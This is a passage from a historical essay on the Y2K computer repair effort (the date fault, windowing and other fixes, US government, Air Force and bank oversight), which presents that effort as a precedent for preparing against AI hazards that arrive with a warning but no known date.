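# The Year 2000 Computer Repair Effort as a Precedent for Preparing Against AI Hazards

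## The two-digit year fault and how it was repaired

The Year 2000 (Y2K) computer problem was a fault in software that stored years as two digits and therefore could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. During the 1990s, governments and firms in many countries worked on remediation, which meant finding the systems that would misread dates, repairing or replacing them, and testing the result. They had to finish before the rollover, the change of date from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000. The worst predictions did not come true, and people still dispute whether the work prevented a disaster or whether the danger was small from the start.

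Y2K was a dated hazard, meaning that people knew in advance what day it would arrive. Many of the hazards that people now expect from AI are undated, meaning that people can only estimate when they will arrive. One example is an AI model that finds vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. Warning of such a hazard may come from a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Whether the warning helps depends on lead time, the time between a usable warning and the harm, because defences take time to finish. In the 1990s anyone could read the lead time for Y2K off a calendar. How the fault worked and what the repairers did with their time largely explain what a known date made possible and how much of that remains possible without one.

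### Why programmers stored two digits

Leaving out the century made sense in the 1960s because it saved two characters on every date, when data often sat on 80-column punched cards and computer storage was very expensive. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, called it a sensible decision for its time. Martyn Thomas led the international Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years, so he had a good view of the subject but also a commercial stake in it. He quoted Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, who reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself, had been proud of the space he saved, and had never expected them to last more than a few years.

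Programmers kept using two-digit years after memory became cheap. The main reason, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, was that new hardware and software had to exchange data with older versions, and writing a program that could handle both four-digit and two-digit years took extra effort. Meanwhile, equipment that experts had expected to become obsolete stayed in use, with layers of updates added. By the 1990s, an enormous amount of old software, known as legacy software, was still in use, often poorly documented and no longer maintained by the people who wrote it.

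Knowing when the fault would cause trouble was not enough to make people start repairs early. Smith, Müller and Tilley (1997), in *The Year 2000 Problem*, a report for Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, wrote that software engineers had commonly known of the problem since at least the 1970s. Their reasons for the slow action included a general dislike of long-range planning and the belief that somebody else would be in charge when the trouble came.

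### What the fault did to a calculation

If a file stores a person's birth year, 1965, as 65, a program run in 1999 correctly computes the person's age as 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000, the same program computes 00 − 65 = −65 instead of 35.

A negative age is easy to notice, but many programs had no provision for a minus sign. *The Year 2000 and 2-Digit Dates* (1998), IBM's planning guide for its customers, warned that such a program would drop the sign. The program would then give a 35-year-old's age as 65, which is plausible and might lead a pension program to start paying. If the program stored that age in a database, every other program that read the database would use the wrong age too.

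Interest calculations use the same subtraction. A loan that runs from July 1998 to July 2005 lasts seven years, but 05 − 98 gives −93, and a program that drops the sign charges interest for 93 years. Sorting goes wrong because 00 comes before 99, which puts the newest records at the front of the file. A program that looks for recent entries at the end will miss them. Expiry checks fail in a similar way. Thomas repeated a story, which he described as hearsay, that in the late 1980s the British retailer Marks and Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900.

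Besides errors in subtraction, programs had two other date problems. Some programmers had given 99 or 00 a special meaning, such as "never expires" or "year unknown", and those codes would now be confused with real years. Others had the leap-year rule wrong. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is a century year not divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year. Programmers who knew only to divide by 4 got 2000 right by luck, as Thomas observed, while those who also knew the exception for century years, but not the 400-year rule, got it wrong.

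The fault was not hard to correct in a single program. IBM attributed the difficulty to the number of programs and the data that passed between them. A bank could repair all its own systems and still receive bad dates from a customer or supplier, and a repaired program that sent four-digit years could cause errors in an unrepaired one that expected two digits.

The errors also began before the rollover. A program fails when it first handles a date after 1999, which can happen years earlier if the program looks ahead. IBM told customers to work out their own "critical event horizon". A firm that made three-year forecasts might reach it in the last quarter of 1996, and a lender on car loans in 1995. One insurer sent out renewal notices for cover running from 1996 to 1900. In December 1999, some British shops had card terminals that looked four working days ahead, and these began to reject valid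 cards. Such failures were a nuisance to the people affected, but they also showed others the hazard, and Thomas credited the early ones with helping to raise the alarm.

### Ways to repair a date

*A Comparison of Year 2000 Solutions* (Fisher, 1998), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, describes three basic techniques besides retiring or replacing a system: expansion, windowing, and a set of encoding tricks that included shifting all the dates.

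**Expansion** means storing the year as four digits. The programmer widens every date field, moves the neighbouring fields along, converts the stored data, including old archives, and then changes every program that reads it. IBM considered this the only complete and long-term solution, but it was also the most laborious. All the programs that shared a file had to change over at the same time, unless the owner wrote a bridge program to translate records between the old and new formats as they passed from one program to another. The owner could then convert programs one at a time. Where a field could not grow, programmers could pack two decimal digits into the space that had held one, so that a four-digit year fitted where a two-digit year had been. IBM advised this only where wider fields cost too much, and reminded readers that the wish to save storage had been a major cause of the problem.

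**Windowing** leaves the stored dates unchanged. The programmer picks a pivot year and inserts a short routine wherever the program uses a date. With a pivot of 30, the routine reads 00–29 as 2000–2029 and 30–99 as 1930–1999. The program again calculates that the person born in 1965 is 35 in 2000, because it now subtracts 1965 from 2000. ESJ's *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999), a trade-press article, gave the unchanged files and databases as the method's attraction. Windowing was therefore cheaper than expansion and easier to test.

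A window covers only 100 years, so with a pivot of 30, a birth year of 1925 stored as 25 is read as 2025. The stored years still sort in the wrong order unless the programmer deals with that separately. Connected programs must also use the same pivot, and they did not always do so. One of IBM's mainframe operating systems read years below 50 as 20xx when an operator set the date. According to Thomas, the start-up software of some personal computers read 00 to 79 as 20xx. A year entered as 60 would be 1960 on the first machine and 2060 on the second.

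A fixed window also expires eventually. Some programmers instead used a sliding window, which does not expire because it moves forward with the current year, though it still cannot cover more than a century. By default, one IBM product's window covered the 80 years before the current date and the 20 years after it.

In the **28-year shift**, the programmer subtracts 28 from every year before the program works on it, so that 1999 becomes 71 and 2000 becomes 72, and adds 28 back wherever a date appears on a screen or a report. The old program runs unchanged in between, and its dates never cross the century boundary.

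The number is 28 because the calendar repeats every 28 years. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so each year moves a given date forward by one weekday, and each leap day moves it by one more. Twenty-eight years contain seven leap days, so the date moves 28 + 7 = 35 days, or exactly five weeks, and falls on the same weekday again. Since 28 is also a multiple of 4, leap years line up with leap years. This holds across 2000 only because 2000 was a leap year. For example, 1 January fell on a Saturday in both 1972 and 2000. Financial and planning programs, which need to know the working days, therefore kept giving correct answers.

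The risk was in the places where dates entered or left the program. The dates in every outside file had to be shifted on the way in, and any report the programmer missed showed dates 28 years too early. Two digits still cover only 100 years, in this case 1928 to 2027, so the shift postponed the fault without removing it.

**Replacement** meant a new system. It was sometimes the only option, because a program is hard to repair without its source code, the text that programmers write and edit. Interviews by Smith and colleagues suggested that up to 20% of source code was inaccessible in some organisations. Thomas noted that suppliers and consultants liked to recommend replacement because they made more money from it. Customers then added features. Projects overran, as software projects commonly do, and because the deadline was fixed, managers cut testing short. Thomas believed that this caused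 later failures, which owners rarely described in public as Y2K failures.

Estimators priced the repair in dollars per line of code. Smith and colleagues cited a general figure of $1.10 from the consultancy Gartner, and a range of $2.02 to $8.52 for military radar systems from the research organisation MITRE. People expected a shortage of skilled programmers to push the price for business software above $4 a line by 1998. According to Thomas, prices instead fell to a few pennies a line because automated tools became very good at finding and correcting the fault. It presumably helped that so many programs had the same fault and that all their owners were looking to buy repairs at the same time.

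### Windows that ran out in 2020

Short of time, owners mostly chose the cheap option. *The Y2k20 bug & bad development* (2021) reproduces a passage in which New Scientist estimated that 80% of the computers repaired in 1999 relied on windowing. In a 2017 lecture, Thomas gave the example of a window from 00 to 19 and said no one knew how many systems would fail as they neared the end of their windows.

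Some systems failed on 1 January 2020. Thousands of cash registers from the Polish maker Novitus could not print receipts, according to *The pull of the present* (2020). Parking meters in New York stopped accepting credit cards. The wrestling game WWE 2K20 stopped working at midnight, and its developer issued a patch, a software change that repairs a flaw, within 24 hours. Until then, players got round the problem by setting their clocks back, according to The FPS Review's *Some Tech Not Ready for the Year 2020*. The potentially most serious case, which caused no failure that day, was a similar flaw in Splunk, a program that many large companies use to search the records of their computer systems. The flaw came to light in November 2019, and the company issued a patch the same week, according to Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020), again quoting New Scientist.

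How many of these failures came from old Y2K repairs is less certain than the headlines suggested. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all* quotes New York's transport department, which said only that the payment software "was configured to end" on that date. That could mean either an expired window or an expired licence. WWE 2K20 went on sale in 2019 and Splunk was founded in 2003, so neither product can have been patched in 1999. Their programmers may have inherited an old routine or taken the same shortcut themselves.

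Dylan Mulvin of the London School of Economics told New Scientist that windowing was "the worst of all possible solutions" because it put the problem off. This seems too harsh. A window was cheap and good enough for a program due to retire in five years, and IBM accepted it in roughly those circumstances. But some programs stayed in use longer than expected, the same mistake programmers had made in the 1960s. Windowing also, in effect, replaced one public deadline with many private ones. Everybody knew about 1 January 2000, but only whoever had chosen the pivot knew the last year of a window, and perhaps nobody did once that person had left.

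### The order of work

In *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, divided the work into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. GAO counted back from the deadline and said agencies should finish repairs by the middle of 1998, leaving about a year and a half to test the repaired systems and put them into service. Willemssen, testifying for GAO the same year, called the challenge managerial rather than technical and added that agencies would have to do the work while their systems kept running (*Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, 1997).

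The work began with an inventory of systems, and Smith and colleagues allowed three to six months for a first pass. The inventory often exposed embarrassing gaps. When Thomas addressed 60 departmental IT directors from a large British group, none felt confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, typically because departed staff had made undocumented changes to private copies of the programs. The inventory also had to cover embedded systems, which are chips with fixed software built into equipment such as pumps, lifts and medical devices. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Staff then had to find the dates within the programs. They could search for names such as DATE, YY or DOB, but one application might contain 40 or 50 date formats, and no automatic search found them all without also producing many false alarms.

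In the next phase, assessment, GAO told agencies to rank each system by how much their work depended on it and by the date it would first fail. An owner can use the second criterion only when a hazard has a known date. Systems at the top of the list had to be ready whatever the cost. Owners who were short of staff could leave systems at the bottom alone and repair them only if they broke, a policy called fix on failure.

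Testing followed the repairs, and GAO expected it to take more than a year and possibly over half of the whole budget. Testers started with single modules, then tested groups of modules, then the complete system, and finished with a trial on real operational data. They also reran old tests to see whether the repair had broken anything that used to work. By the summer of 1998, GAO was circulating a draft testing guide. Nextgov's *GAO circulates draft Y2K testing guide* (1998) reported that the guide added end-to-end tests, which check a whole chain of connected systems.

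The most distinctive test was to set the clock forward. For a personal computer, IBM's procedure was to set the date to 31 December 1999 and the time to 23:58, wait two minutes, and check the date, then repeat the test with the power off during the wait. Larger systems needed more combinations, so testers ran dates from before and after the rollover with the clock set before it and then after it. They also checked that the system accepted 29 February 2000 and rejected 29 February 1900.

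Some owners who tested their systems with the new date were surprised by what failed. Chrysler shut an assembly plant in Michigan in 1997 and turned its clocks to the last day of 1999. The security system then let nobody in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. When engineers ran the systems of London's Millennium Dome through midnight, error messages scrolled off the screen faster than anyone could read them. Thomas collected all three cases, and such a collection naturally favours dramatic failures over tests in which nothing happened, so the cases are not a guide to how common the fault was. But each owner learned of a specific fault in its own equipment with months or years left to act on it.

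Unlike most hazards, the two-digit year fault could be tested in advance. It was already in the machine, and anyone could trigger it by typing in a date. Without relying on a forecast or a consultant, owners could find out whether a given system would stop, and they could repeat the test afterward to see whether the repair had worked.

Rehearsing the date change by moving the clock forward had its own dangers. Passwords and licences could all expire at once, and a system that automatically deleted files after one year would delete everything created before 1999 if its clock was set to 1 January 2000. IBM therefore insisted on a separate test system with its own copy of the data. It also cautioned that a clock test would reveal many faults but not all. GAO put the share of software errors that formal testing uncovers at about 80–90%, with the rest found in use, so GAO wanted the final tests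 finished by the autumn of 1999, while there was still time to correct any faults that appeared.

Contingency plans covered the remainder. They described how an organisation would carry on if a system failed anyway, for instance by going back to paper or hiring a contractor. GAO published a guide to contingency planning in August 1998, and the outline in IT Law Wiki's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* includes a phase for testing the plans. A last guide, GAO's *Y2K Computing Challenge* (October 1999), dealt only with the final days of 1999 and the first days of 2000. It had agencies rehearse their procedures for those days in advance.

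## The United States government: from early warnings to a repair programme

An American computer scientist published a warning about two-digit years in 1971, 28 years before the rollover. The White House appointed a full-time coordinator in February 1998, when less than two years remained. The federal government therefore left most of its lead time unused, even though the date of the hazard was known.

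### Warnings from 1971 to 1996

Robert Bemer helped develop COBOL, a programming language for business, and ASCII, the standard code for letters and digits inside computers. According to a timeline in Time magazine, he and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying in 1960 for four-digit years. In 1967 the White House told the National Bureau of Standards to settle the question, and the bureau kept two-digit years under pressure from the Pentagon.

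Bemer published his warning in 1971 in "What's the Date?", an editorial in the Honeywell Computer Journal, and repeated it in February 1979 in "Time and the Computer", an article in the magazine Interface Age. In his own list of his work, the Computer History Museum's *Published Papers of Robert W. Bemer* (2019), he labelled them the first and second published warnings in the world. His own claim to have been first deserves some caution, but Doran and Lott (2018), in *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers*, also credited him with the first public identification of the problem. They noted that Interface Age had a much wider circulation than the Honeywell journal, which may be why Time called the 1979 article the first widely published prediction.

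Doran and Lott described Bemer as working tirelessly to make the government act, but the titles in his list of publications suggest that he wrote nothing more about the date problem between 1979 and a speech to a government conference in December 1997. He also founded a software company that year. The early articles had little effect. Time's *The History And The Hype* reported that they met with derision, and that the Pentagon promised around 1974 to adopt dates that included the century and then did nothing.

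In 1984 Jerome and Marilyn Murray published *Computers in crisis* (Murray and Murray, 1984), with a subtitle about averting "the coming worldwide computer systems collapse". Chen (2014), in a New Museum project that borrowed the title, called it the first book on the problem. Twelve years later the Murrays published *The year 2000 computing crisis* (Murray and Murray, 1996). Its subtitle offered a "date conversion plan" and it came with a computer disc, presumably because readers by then wanted instructions more than warnings.

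Peter de Jager, a Canadian, noticed the fault in 1977 in his first job, as a computer operator at IBM. While entering the date in a banking system, he typed 77 for the year and wondered whether the century made any difference to the machine. When he told his manager that the system would not work in 2000, the manager laughed, according to Time. *Doomsday 2000* (de Jager, 1993), published in the trade paper Computerworld that September, compared the industry to a driver who sees a crash coming, except that "we're accelerating toward disaster". De Jager had been asking audiences at professional meetings how many were working on the problem. He wrote, in a passage that Slate quoted, that he counted a group as enlightened if one in ten raised a hand.

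By then there was also evidence from tests. *The Year 2000 Problem* (House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight, 1998) reports that in 1993 staff at NORAD, the command that watches North American airspace for attack, simulated the date change and experienced a total system blackout.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York commissioned a study of Y2K from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, and then took the problem to President Clinton (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K Aftermath*, 2000). His letter of 31 July 1996 asked Clinton to put an aide in charge and to have every federal agency ready by 1 January 1999, leaving a year for testing. Moynihan quoted the letter in a later statement, which Nuri (1998) reposted to a mailing list. He wanted the same deadline for every firm that did business with the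 government, and suggested that the military might take command. The White House did not take up his proposal (*Y2K Aftermath*, 2000). In 1997 he told the Senate that financial experts in England now thought it too late to solve the problem completely (Moynihan, *On All Shores*, 1997).

### Why the work started so late

Leaving the century out of dates saved money every month, while the cost of doing so was decades away. *Why You Need To Understand Y2k*, a 1999 historical essay in *Invention & Technology*, estimates that dates filled perhaps 3% of all stored data, so dropping the century saved on the order of 1%. That was worth having in 1963, when leasing one megabyte of disk storage cost about $175 a month.

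Competition then kept two-digit years in use on the next generation of machines. IBM designed its System/360 of 1964 with enough capacity for four-digit years. Shortly before its release, Honeywell announced a cheap rival that could run programs written for an older IBM model, including their two-digit years. IBM hurried to make the System/360 run the old programs too, so it kept its customers, but their programs still used two-digit years. An IBM manager who insisted on four digits would have lost sales in 1964 to prevent a fault in 2000.

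Public officials had similar reasons to wait. The House committee found that managers put repairs off for as long as they could because repairs gave an organisation nothing new. The Senate special committee added that the expense was hard to justify to taxpayers or shareholders, and that few people wanted to be associated with a repair that might fail. An official who paid for repairs in 1985 would also probably have left before anyone could see the benefit.

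Some also hoped that the problem would go away by itself. Early programmers had reason to expect that owners would soon replace their systems, since the computers of 1970 bore little resemblance to those of 1950. But owners replaced the machines and kept the programs, because a program that has worked for years is valuable and a new one brings new errors. In the 1990s managers hoped instead for an automatic repair tool. *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* (Nunno, 1999), a briefing for Congress, reported that many had at first assumed an easy technical solution would appear. The Senate special committee thought a universal tool unlikely, given more than 500 programming languages and an estimated 36 million programs.

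The economic historian Paul David, as reported in the Invention & Technology essay, also blamed "just in time" engineering, the practice of committing money as late as possible in case circumstances change or something better turns up. Waiting was fairly reasonable given a known deadline, since a program retired in 1995 needed no repair and the price of repairing a line of code did eventually fall. But an owner could wait safely only if he knew how long the work would take, and finding that out required an inventory, which was the first thing owners postponed.

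### Hearings, grades and a coordinator

The executive branch started small in 1995, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set up a committee of agencies led by the Social Security Administration. The committee ran a website and wrote a guide to good practice, from which GAO and the agencies took the five phases of work. It also worked on purchasing. An August 1997 rule required agencies to buy only systems that handled all dates correctly, and required suppliers to upgrade any others before they would first fail. The rule at least stopped agencies from adding to the problem while they repaired existing systems.

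Pressure came mostly from Congress. Stephen Horn, a California Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on government management, held his first Y2K hearing on 16 April 1996, three months before Moynihan's letter. By October 1998 House committees had held more than 40 hearings on it. Horn's report cards were probably his most effective way of getting attention. Each agency sent OMB a quarterly progress report, and his staff used these reports, their own inquiries and GAO's to give letter grades. The executive branch got an F in June 1998 and a D in September, when the Departments of Justice and Education each fell from a D to an F, and Energy and Health and Human Services each got a second F in a row.

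Horn's grades may have been too severe, since he was grading an administration of the other party and the Democratic staff of his subcommittee took no part in preparing them. But the grades were based on figures from the agencies, which had an incentive to make themselves look good. The Senate special committee compared self-reporting to letting students mark their own tests, though it gave the federal government credit for publishing its results at all.

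Congress and the White House also argued about the cost. In 1997 OMB estimated that the federal government would spend $2.3 billion. The estimate had reached $2.8 billion by 10 July of that year, when members at a hearing doubted both the figure and the timetable (Washington Technology, 1997). By August 1998 OMB's estimate was $5.4 billion, while GAO added up the agencies' own figures and got $6.3 billion. Horn told the government to be ready for more than $10 billion, and the consultancy Gartner had forecast $30 billion. The estimates differed by a factor of thirteen, even though everyone knew the date and understood the fault. The government eventually spent about $8.5 billion, nearly four times OMB's first 1997 figure and less than a third of Gartner's.

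The other dispute was over who should be in charge. In July 1997 Horn and his colleague Constance Morella asked Clinton to appoint a senior official and to explain the problem to the public himself. Morella told reporters that House leaders of both parties backed a "czar" because they thought OMB's scrutiny was too weak (Route Fifty's *Hill calls for 2000 czar*, 1997). Senator Robert Bennett of Utah made the same request in November. On 4 February 1998 Clinton signed Executive Order 13073, which created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, and chose John Koskinen to chair it. Koskinen had been OMB's deputy director for management until the previous July (the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen*, 1998). He took office in March, 20 months after Moynihan had asked for such an official.

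Until then, each agency had largely managed its own repairs. Koskinen's job was to oversee all of them, speak for the executive branch, and deal with the states, foreign governments and private industry. The council formed more than 20 working groups for sectors such as energy, health care and food. In October 1998, Horn's committee complained that the council had published little about the groups' work and that the groups offered no national strategy for power, telephones and water. Koskinen could not order a private utility to repair anything, so the groups depended on persuasion and on trade associations' willingness to collect information.

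Clinton gave a speech on Y2K at the National Academy of Sciences in July 1998. Route Fifty's *President makes year 2000 stump speech* (1998) called it his administration's most public statement on the subject so far, but Horn's committee dismissed it as "preaching to the choir". Clinton finally raised Y2K in his State of the Union address in January 1999.

The Senate voted unanimously on 2 April 1998 to create its special committee, with Bennett as chairman. Bennett had begun with the agencies that supervise banks and found that his banking subcommittee had no jurisdiction over other industries. The new committee could not write legislation, so the Senate leadership filled it with members who sat on committees that could. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money in the autumn of 1998, of which $626 million was left by April 1999.

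### Social Security and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, started early and was already ahead of the other agencies in 1995. In February 1999 the Senate special committee judged that the agency was prepared, though the committee expected the government as a whole to miss the deadline for some of its most important systems. The agency's work presumably helped, since dealing with people's retirement requires looking years ahead.

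Social Security had a head start but still depended on others. Agencies that pay benefits send data to the Treasury, which passes instructions to the banks, so a pension might fail to arrive even if every program at Social Security worked. According to the House committee, only two federal agencies, the National Science Foundation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had identified all their data exchange partners and reached agreements with them by August 1998. Social Security, which had the best reputation of any agency for Y2K work, was still waiting on its partners sixteen months before the rollover.

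The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, started late, although another branch of the Department of Transportation already knew about the fault. The Federal Highway Administration had learned of it in the late 1980s and begun repairs, but nobody else in the department acted on the information. Michael Huerta, the department's acting chief information officer, told Horn's subcommittee in February 1997 that he had not known there was a Year 2000 problem until he took the post in August 1996.

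The department received a D in September 1998, and Horn warned that air traffic could face serious disruption for an extended period after the rollover. He said he had great faith in Jane Garvey, the FAA's head, but could not grade on faith. By February 1999 the Senate special committee found that the FAA had made "great strides" in a year but was still at risk. The FAA's recovery suggests that a large agency could make up a good deal of lost time once its leaders made the repairs their priority. But the FAA had little room for error, while Social Security could spend the same months testing.

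### Working to a date nobody could move

Because the date of the rollover was fixed, planners could set deadlines by working back from it. The administration chose 31 March 1999, a later target than GAO or Moynihan had wanted. That left nine months before the rollover, about the minimum that Horn's committee thought testing and independent checks would take. Some managers set earlier deadlines of their own. The director of the Department of Agriculture's National Finance Center froze all other requests for changes to its systems until staff had repaired and tested the most important programs and put them back into service. The freeze was unpopular, but the centre met its own deadline of 30 June 1998.

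Because all agencies used the same five phases and had the same deadline, Congress could compare them and project their progress. The counts covered "mission-critical" systems, which agencies needed for their essential functions. Officials called a system compliant once it could handle dates from 2000 onward.

| Date | Systems counted | Share compliant |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 1998 | About 7,300 across the executive branch | 50% |
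| 15 November 1998 | 2,581 at the Department of Defense | 52% |
| March 1999, as the House committee projected in 1998 | Executive branch | 66% |
| March 1999, as OMB reported | Executive branch | 79% |
| 31 March 1999, the administration's target | Executive branch | 100% |

The projection assumed that agencies would keep working at their mid-1998 pace. They beat it by 13 percentage points but still missed the target. Perhaps the hearings, the new money and Koskinen sped them up. Large repair projects also tend to finish many systems at once near the end, so the committee's constant-pace projection may have been too pessimistic. Either way, officials knew in the autumn of 1998 that they were behind and roughly by how much, which they could not have worked out without a date to measure against.

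One weakness of the percentages was that agencies largely decided for themselves which systems counted as mission-critical. Singling out these systems made triage possible, and Nunno described how lack of time forced agencies to concentrate on them and take staff from other projects. But most of the government's computers fell outside the category, and Horn's committee thought it unwise to ignore them, many of which still mattered to some people.

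The fixed date also made it riskier to replace old systems, as many agencies planned to do. A late replacement is normally embarrassing and expensive, but this time it would have left an agency with only its faulty old system when 2000 arrived. The committee called replacement a high-risk strategy and wrote that the deadline could not be extended. A witness told the committee that about 80% of computer projects costing more than $5 million failed.

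Two Australian environmental researchers, Aidan Davison and John Phillimore, later asked why governments had acted on Y2K and not on climate change. According to Slate's summary of their paper, their first reason was that Y2K would be over after a single date, and political systems cope better with one-off events than with long-running ones. They also thought it helped that the computer industry was used to constant patching, and that most people saw the fault as a design error with no moral lesson about how to live. These explanations are plausible, but they applied equally in 1979, when Bemer's second article got no response. Officials seem to have acted only once the date was close enough to fall within their own budgets and terms of office.

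### Laws to make firms talk

Organisations needed to know how far their suppliers' repairs had progressed, and they benefited from hearing what others had found. Officials in Baton Rouge discovered that the pumps and ladders on their fire trucks depended on embedded chips. When they told a congressional hearing in August 1998, their counterparts from New Orleans admitted that they had never thought to check. Public bodies had little to lose by such an admission, but a company that told its customers about a faulty product might have the statement used against it in a lawsuit, and one that announced it was behind schedule might see its share price fall.

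Customers with enough buying power could sometimes get answers anyway. The Department of Veterans Affairs, a major buyer of medical devices, got more replies from manufacturers than the Food and Drug Administration did. But the department kept its database private, and the public list covered only 30 to 40% of devices. For everyone else, Congress tried to change the incentives by law.

The **Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act** of 19 October 1998 gave companies' good-faith statements about Y2K what the Senate special committee called a basic level of protection. A supplier could tell a customer its test results with less fear that an honest mistake would count against it in court. Some lawyers had argued that disclosure would not add to a company's liability, but companies that believed otherwise had kept quiet. The act gave companies no positive reason to disclose. Four months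 after it passed, the committee still found disclosure poor, and firms still cited lawsuits and loss of competitive advantage as their reasons. Four months is a short time in which to judge the act, however, and some of the exchange it encouraged would have taken place privately between firms, where the committee could not count it.

**Securities law** compels companies with publicly traded shares to tell investors about serious risks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the rule. In November 1997 Bennett introduced a bill, the CRASH Protection Act, to make the SEC demand more detail about Y2K. The threat of the bill alone led the SEC to do more to publicise the subject. The disclosures that companies filed in March 1998 were still disappointing. Some left out Y2K altogether on the ground that it posed no material threat to their business. In off-the-record talks with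 Senate staff, many companies suggested that they would rather pay an SEC fine than see their share price drop. Unattributed remarks are weak evidence, but the preference is plausible, since a fine costs a large company far less than a fall of a few per cent in its market value. After another hearing in June the SEC issued more detailed guidance, and it later took action against brokers that had failed to report.

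The **Y2K Act** of July 1999 dealt with lawsuits over the failures themselves. Some estimates put the possible cost of litigation at $1 trillion, and customers had already sued the maker of the accounting program Quicken for making them pay for a corrected version. One provision, quoted in the National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, offered a defence to defendants who could prove they had made a reasonable effort in good faith to anticipate, prevent and repair a failure. Signed operating logs from the time could serve as proof. This rewarded organisations for looking for faults and recording what they did about them. The same logs would presumably be awkward for a firm that had found a fault and not fixed it, so the provision also encouraged repairs. Because the Act came less than six months before 2000, it probably improved record-keeping more than it increased the number of repairs.

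### What the Air Force kept

The Air Force is the clearest example of how fear of blame affected the work. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, studied the Air Force's effort after the rollover. The Air Force had told its people to exercise "due diligence" without defining the phrase, and staff took it to mean doing everything possible. The researchers connected this with the Y2K Act, but the fear evidently began before the law, because one warning they quoted, that a person who certified a system might end up testifying in court, dates from 1998.

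Senior leaders responded by refusing to accept any risk. The Air Force had sorted its systems by importance, as GAO advised, but in practice this made little difference. One manager spent days answering questions from the Pentagon about systems in the lowest category, whose users said they would use pencil and paper if the computer broke. Another had to spend a week recertifying a system after a minor change because he could not guarantee it would not fail. Staff at one base checked whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was compliant. An official at one command said that, for practical purposes, every system received the same scrutiny.

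These complaints come mainly from computer managers, who deal with faults every day and resented the paperwork. Their superiors also had a case, because they could not get a straight answer about whether a system would work. Manufacturers' assurances were of limited use, since a compliant part could still fail when connected to others. In a two-day test at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi, systems that had passed as compliant showed date faults. The study did not measure whether the effort was worth its cost. It does show that a fixed deadline, which ought to force people to set priorities, can also remove any reason to stop before it arrives, because they can always use the remaining time to check something else.

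While planning for Y2K failures, the Air Force found that many units' plans for working without their computers were out of date. During visits to some bases, nobody could find the plans. Each unit had planned for itself, with little thought for what it needed from others, so Y2K leaders began to build plans around whole missions. They also compiled an inventory of systems across the Air Force. Many managers became convinced that computer risk was a matter for commanders as well as technicians, and that the complexity of the Air Force's own systems could cause serious trouble even without an enemy's involvement.

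The researchers found that little of this carried over into the later programmes on computer security and critical infrastructure protection. Those programmes concentrated on hostile attacks, and Y2K did not fit their categories. The inventory would quickly go out of date unless somebody paid to maintain it, and security staff wanted to restrict access to it because an enemy could use it as a list of targets. The Senate special committee was more positive in its final report of February 2000, counting better-informed executives and new partnerships with industry among the lasting benefits. However, the committee was partly describing its own achievements, and it was writing only two months after the date change.

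One official told the researchers that the Air Force had learned to treat Y2K as a problem for the whole organisation, but had then handed infrastructure protection back to the communications and computing staff. Those staff were now struggling to get attention for their work, as the Y2K staff had, but without a fixed date to cite.

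## Banks and markets: joint tests, inspections and emergency cash

Unlike Koskinen, bank supervisors could order the firms they oversaw to make repairs. Finance also ran on a few shared networks, so thousands of firms could test together. Besides overseeing repairs, regulators had to guard against a panic, because customers and lenders who expected trouble might withdraw their money before midnight and cause a crisis even if every computer worked.

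### Why finance was exposed

Banks and securities firms use dates to calculate interest, settle trades and determine when loans fall due. *Y2K Options and the Liquidity Premium in Treasury Bond Markets* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2006) listed vanished stock trades and customers locked out of their accounts among the possible results of a misread date. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, examined about 90 million lines of its own code and had to repair about a tenth of them, according to the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *United States: Y2K Special Liquidity Facility*.

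A firm could also lose money because of a fault in someone else's computers. In a July 1999 report to Congress, the SEC (1999) gave the example of a firm that makes a trade in December and cannot process the payment in January. The New York Fed explained in 1998 that one purchase by a mutual fund might involve clearing firms, several banks, a national payment system and SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. Computerworld reported that SWIFT handled more than 3 million messages a day.

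This concentration also made the industry easier to check, because inspecting one supplier could provide information for many banks. Nearly all banks bought at least some of their data processing from outside companies, and regulators examined 256 of these suppliers and passed the results to the client banks.

### What the examiners checked

The federal bank regulators set common deadlines. Donna Tanoue, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), described them to Congress in *Status of Year 2000 Progress in the Banking and Financial Services Sector* (Tanoue, 1999). The FDIC insures bank deposits and directly supervised 5,867 banks. By 30 June 1999, a bank had to finish testing its mission-critical systems, have most of them back in service, and largely complete its contingency plans. Examiners also asked whether the bank had checked that its major customers were ready,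 since a borrower whose computers failed might not repay.

Examiners gave each bank one of three ratings. "Satisfactory" meant that a bank was on or close to its own schedule, had only minor weaknesses, and had directors who understood the risk. "Needs Improvement" went to banks that would probably miss the testing deadlines or had not finished checking their customers. "Unsatisfactory" meant that a bank was seriously behind and its managers did not understand the problem.

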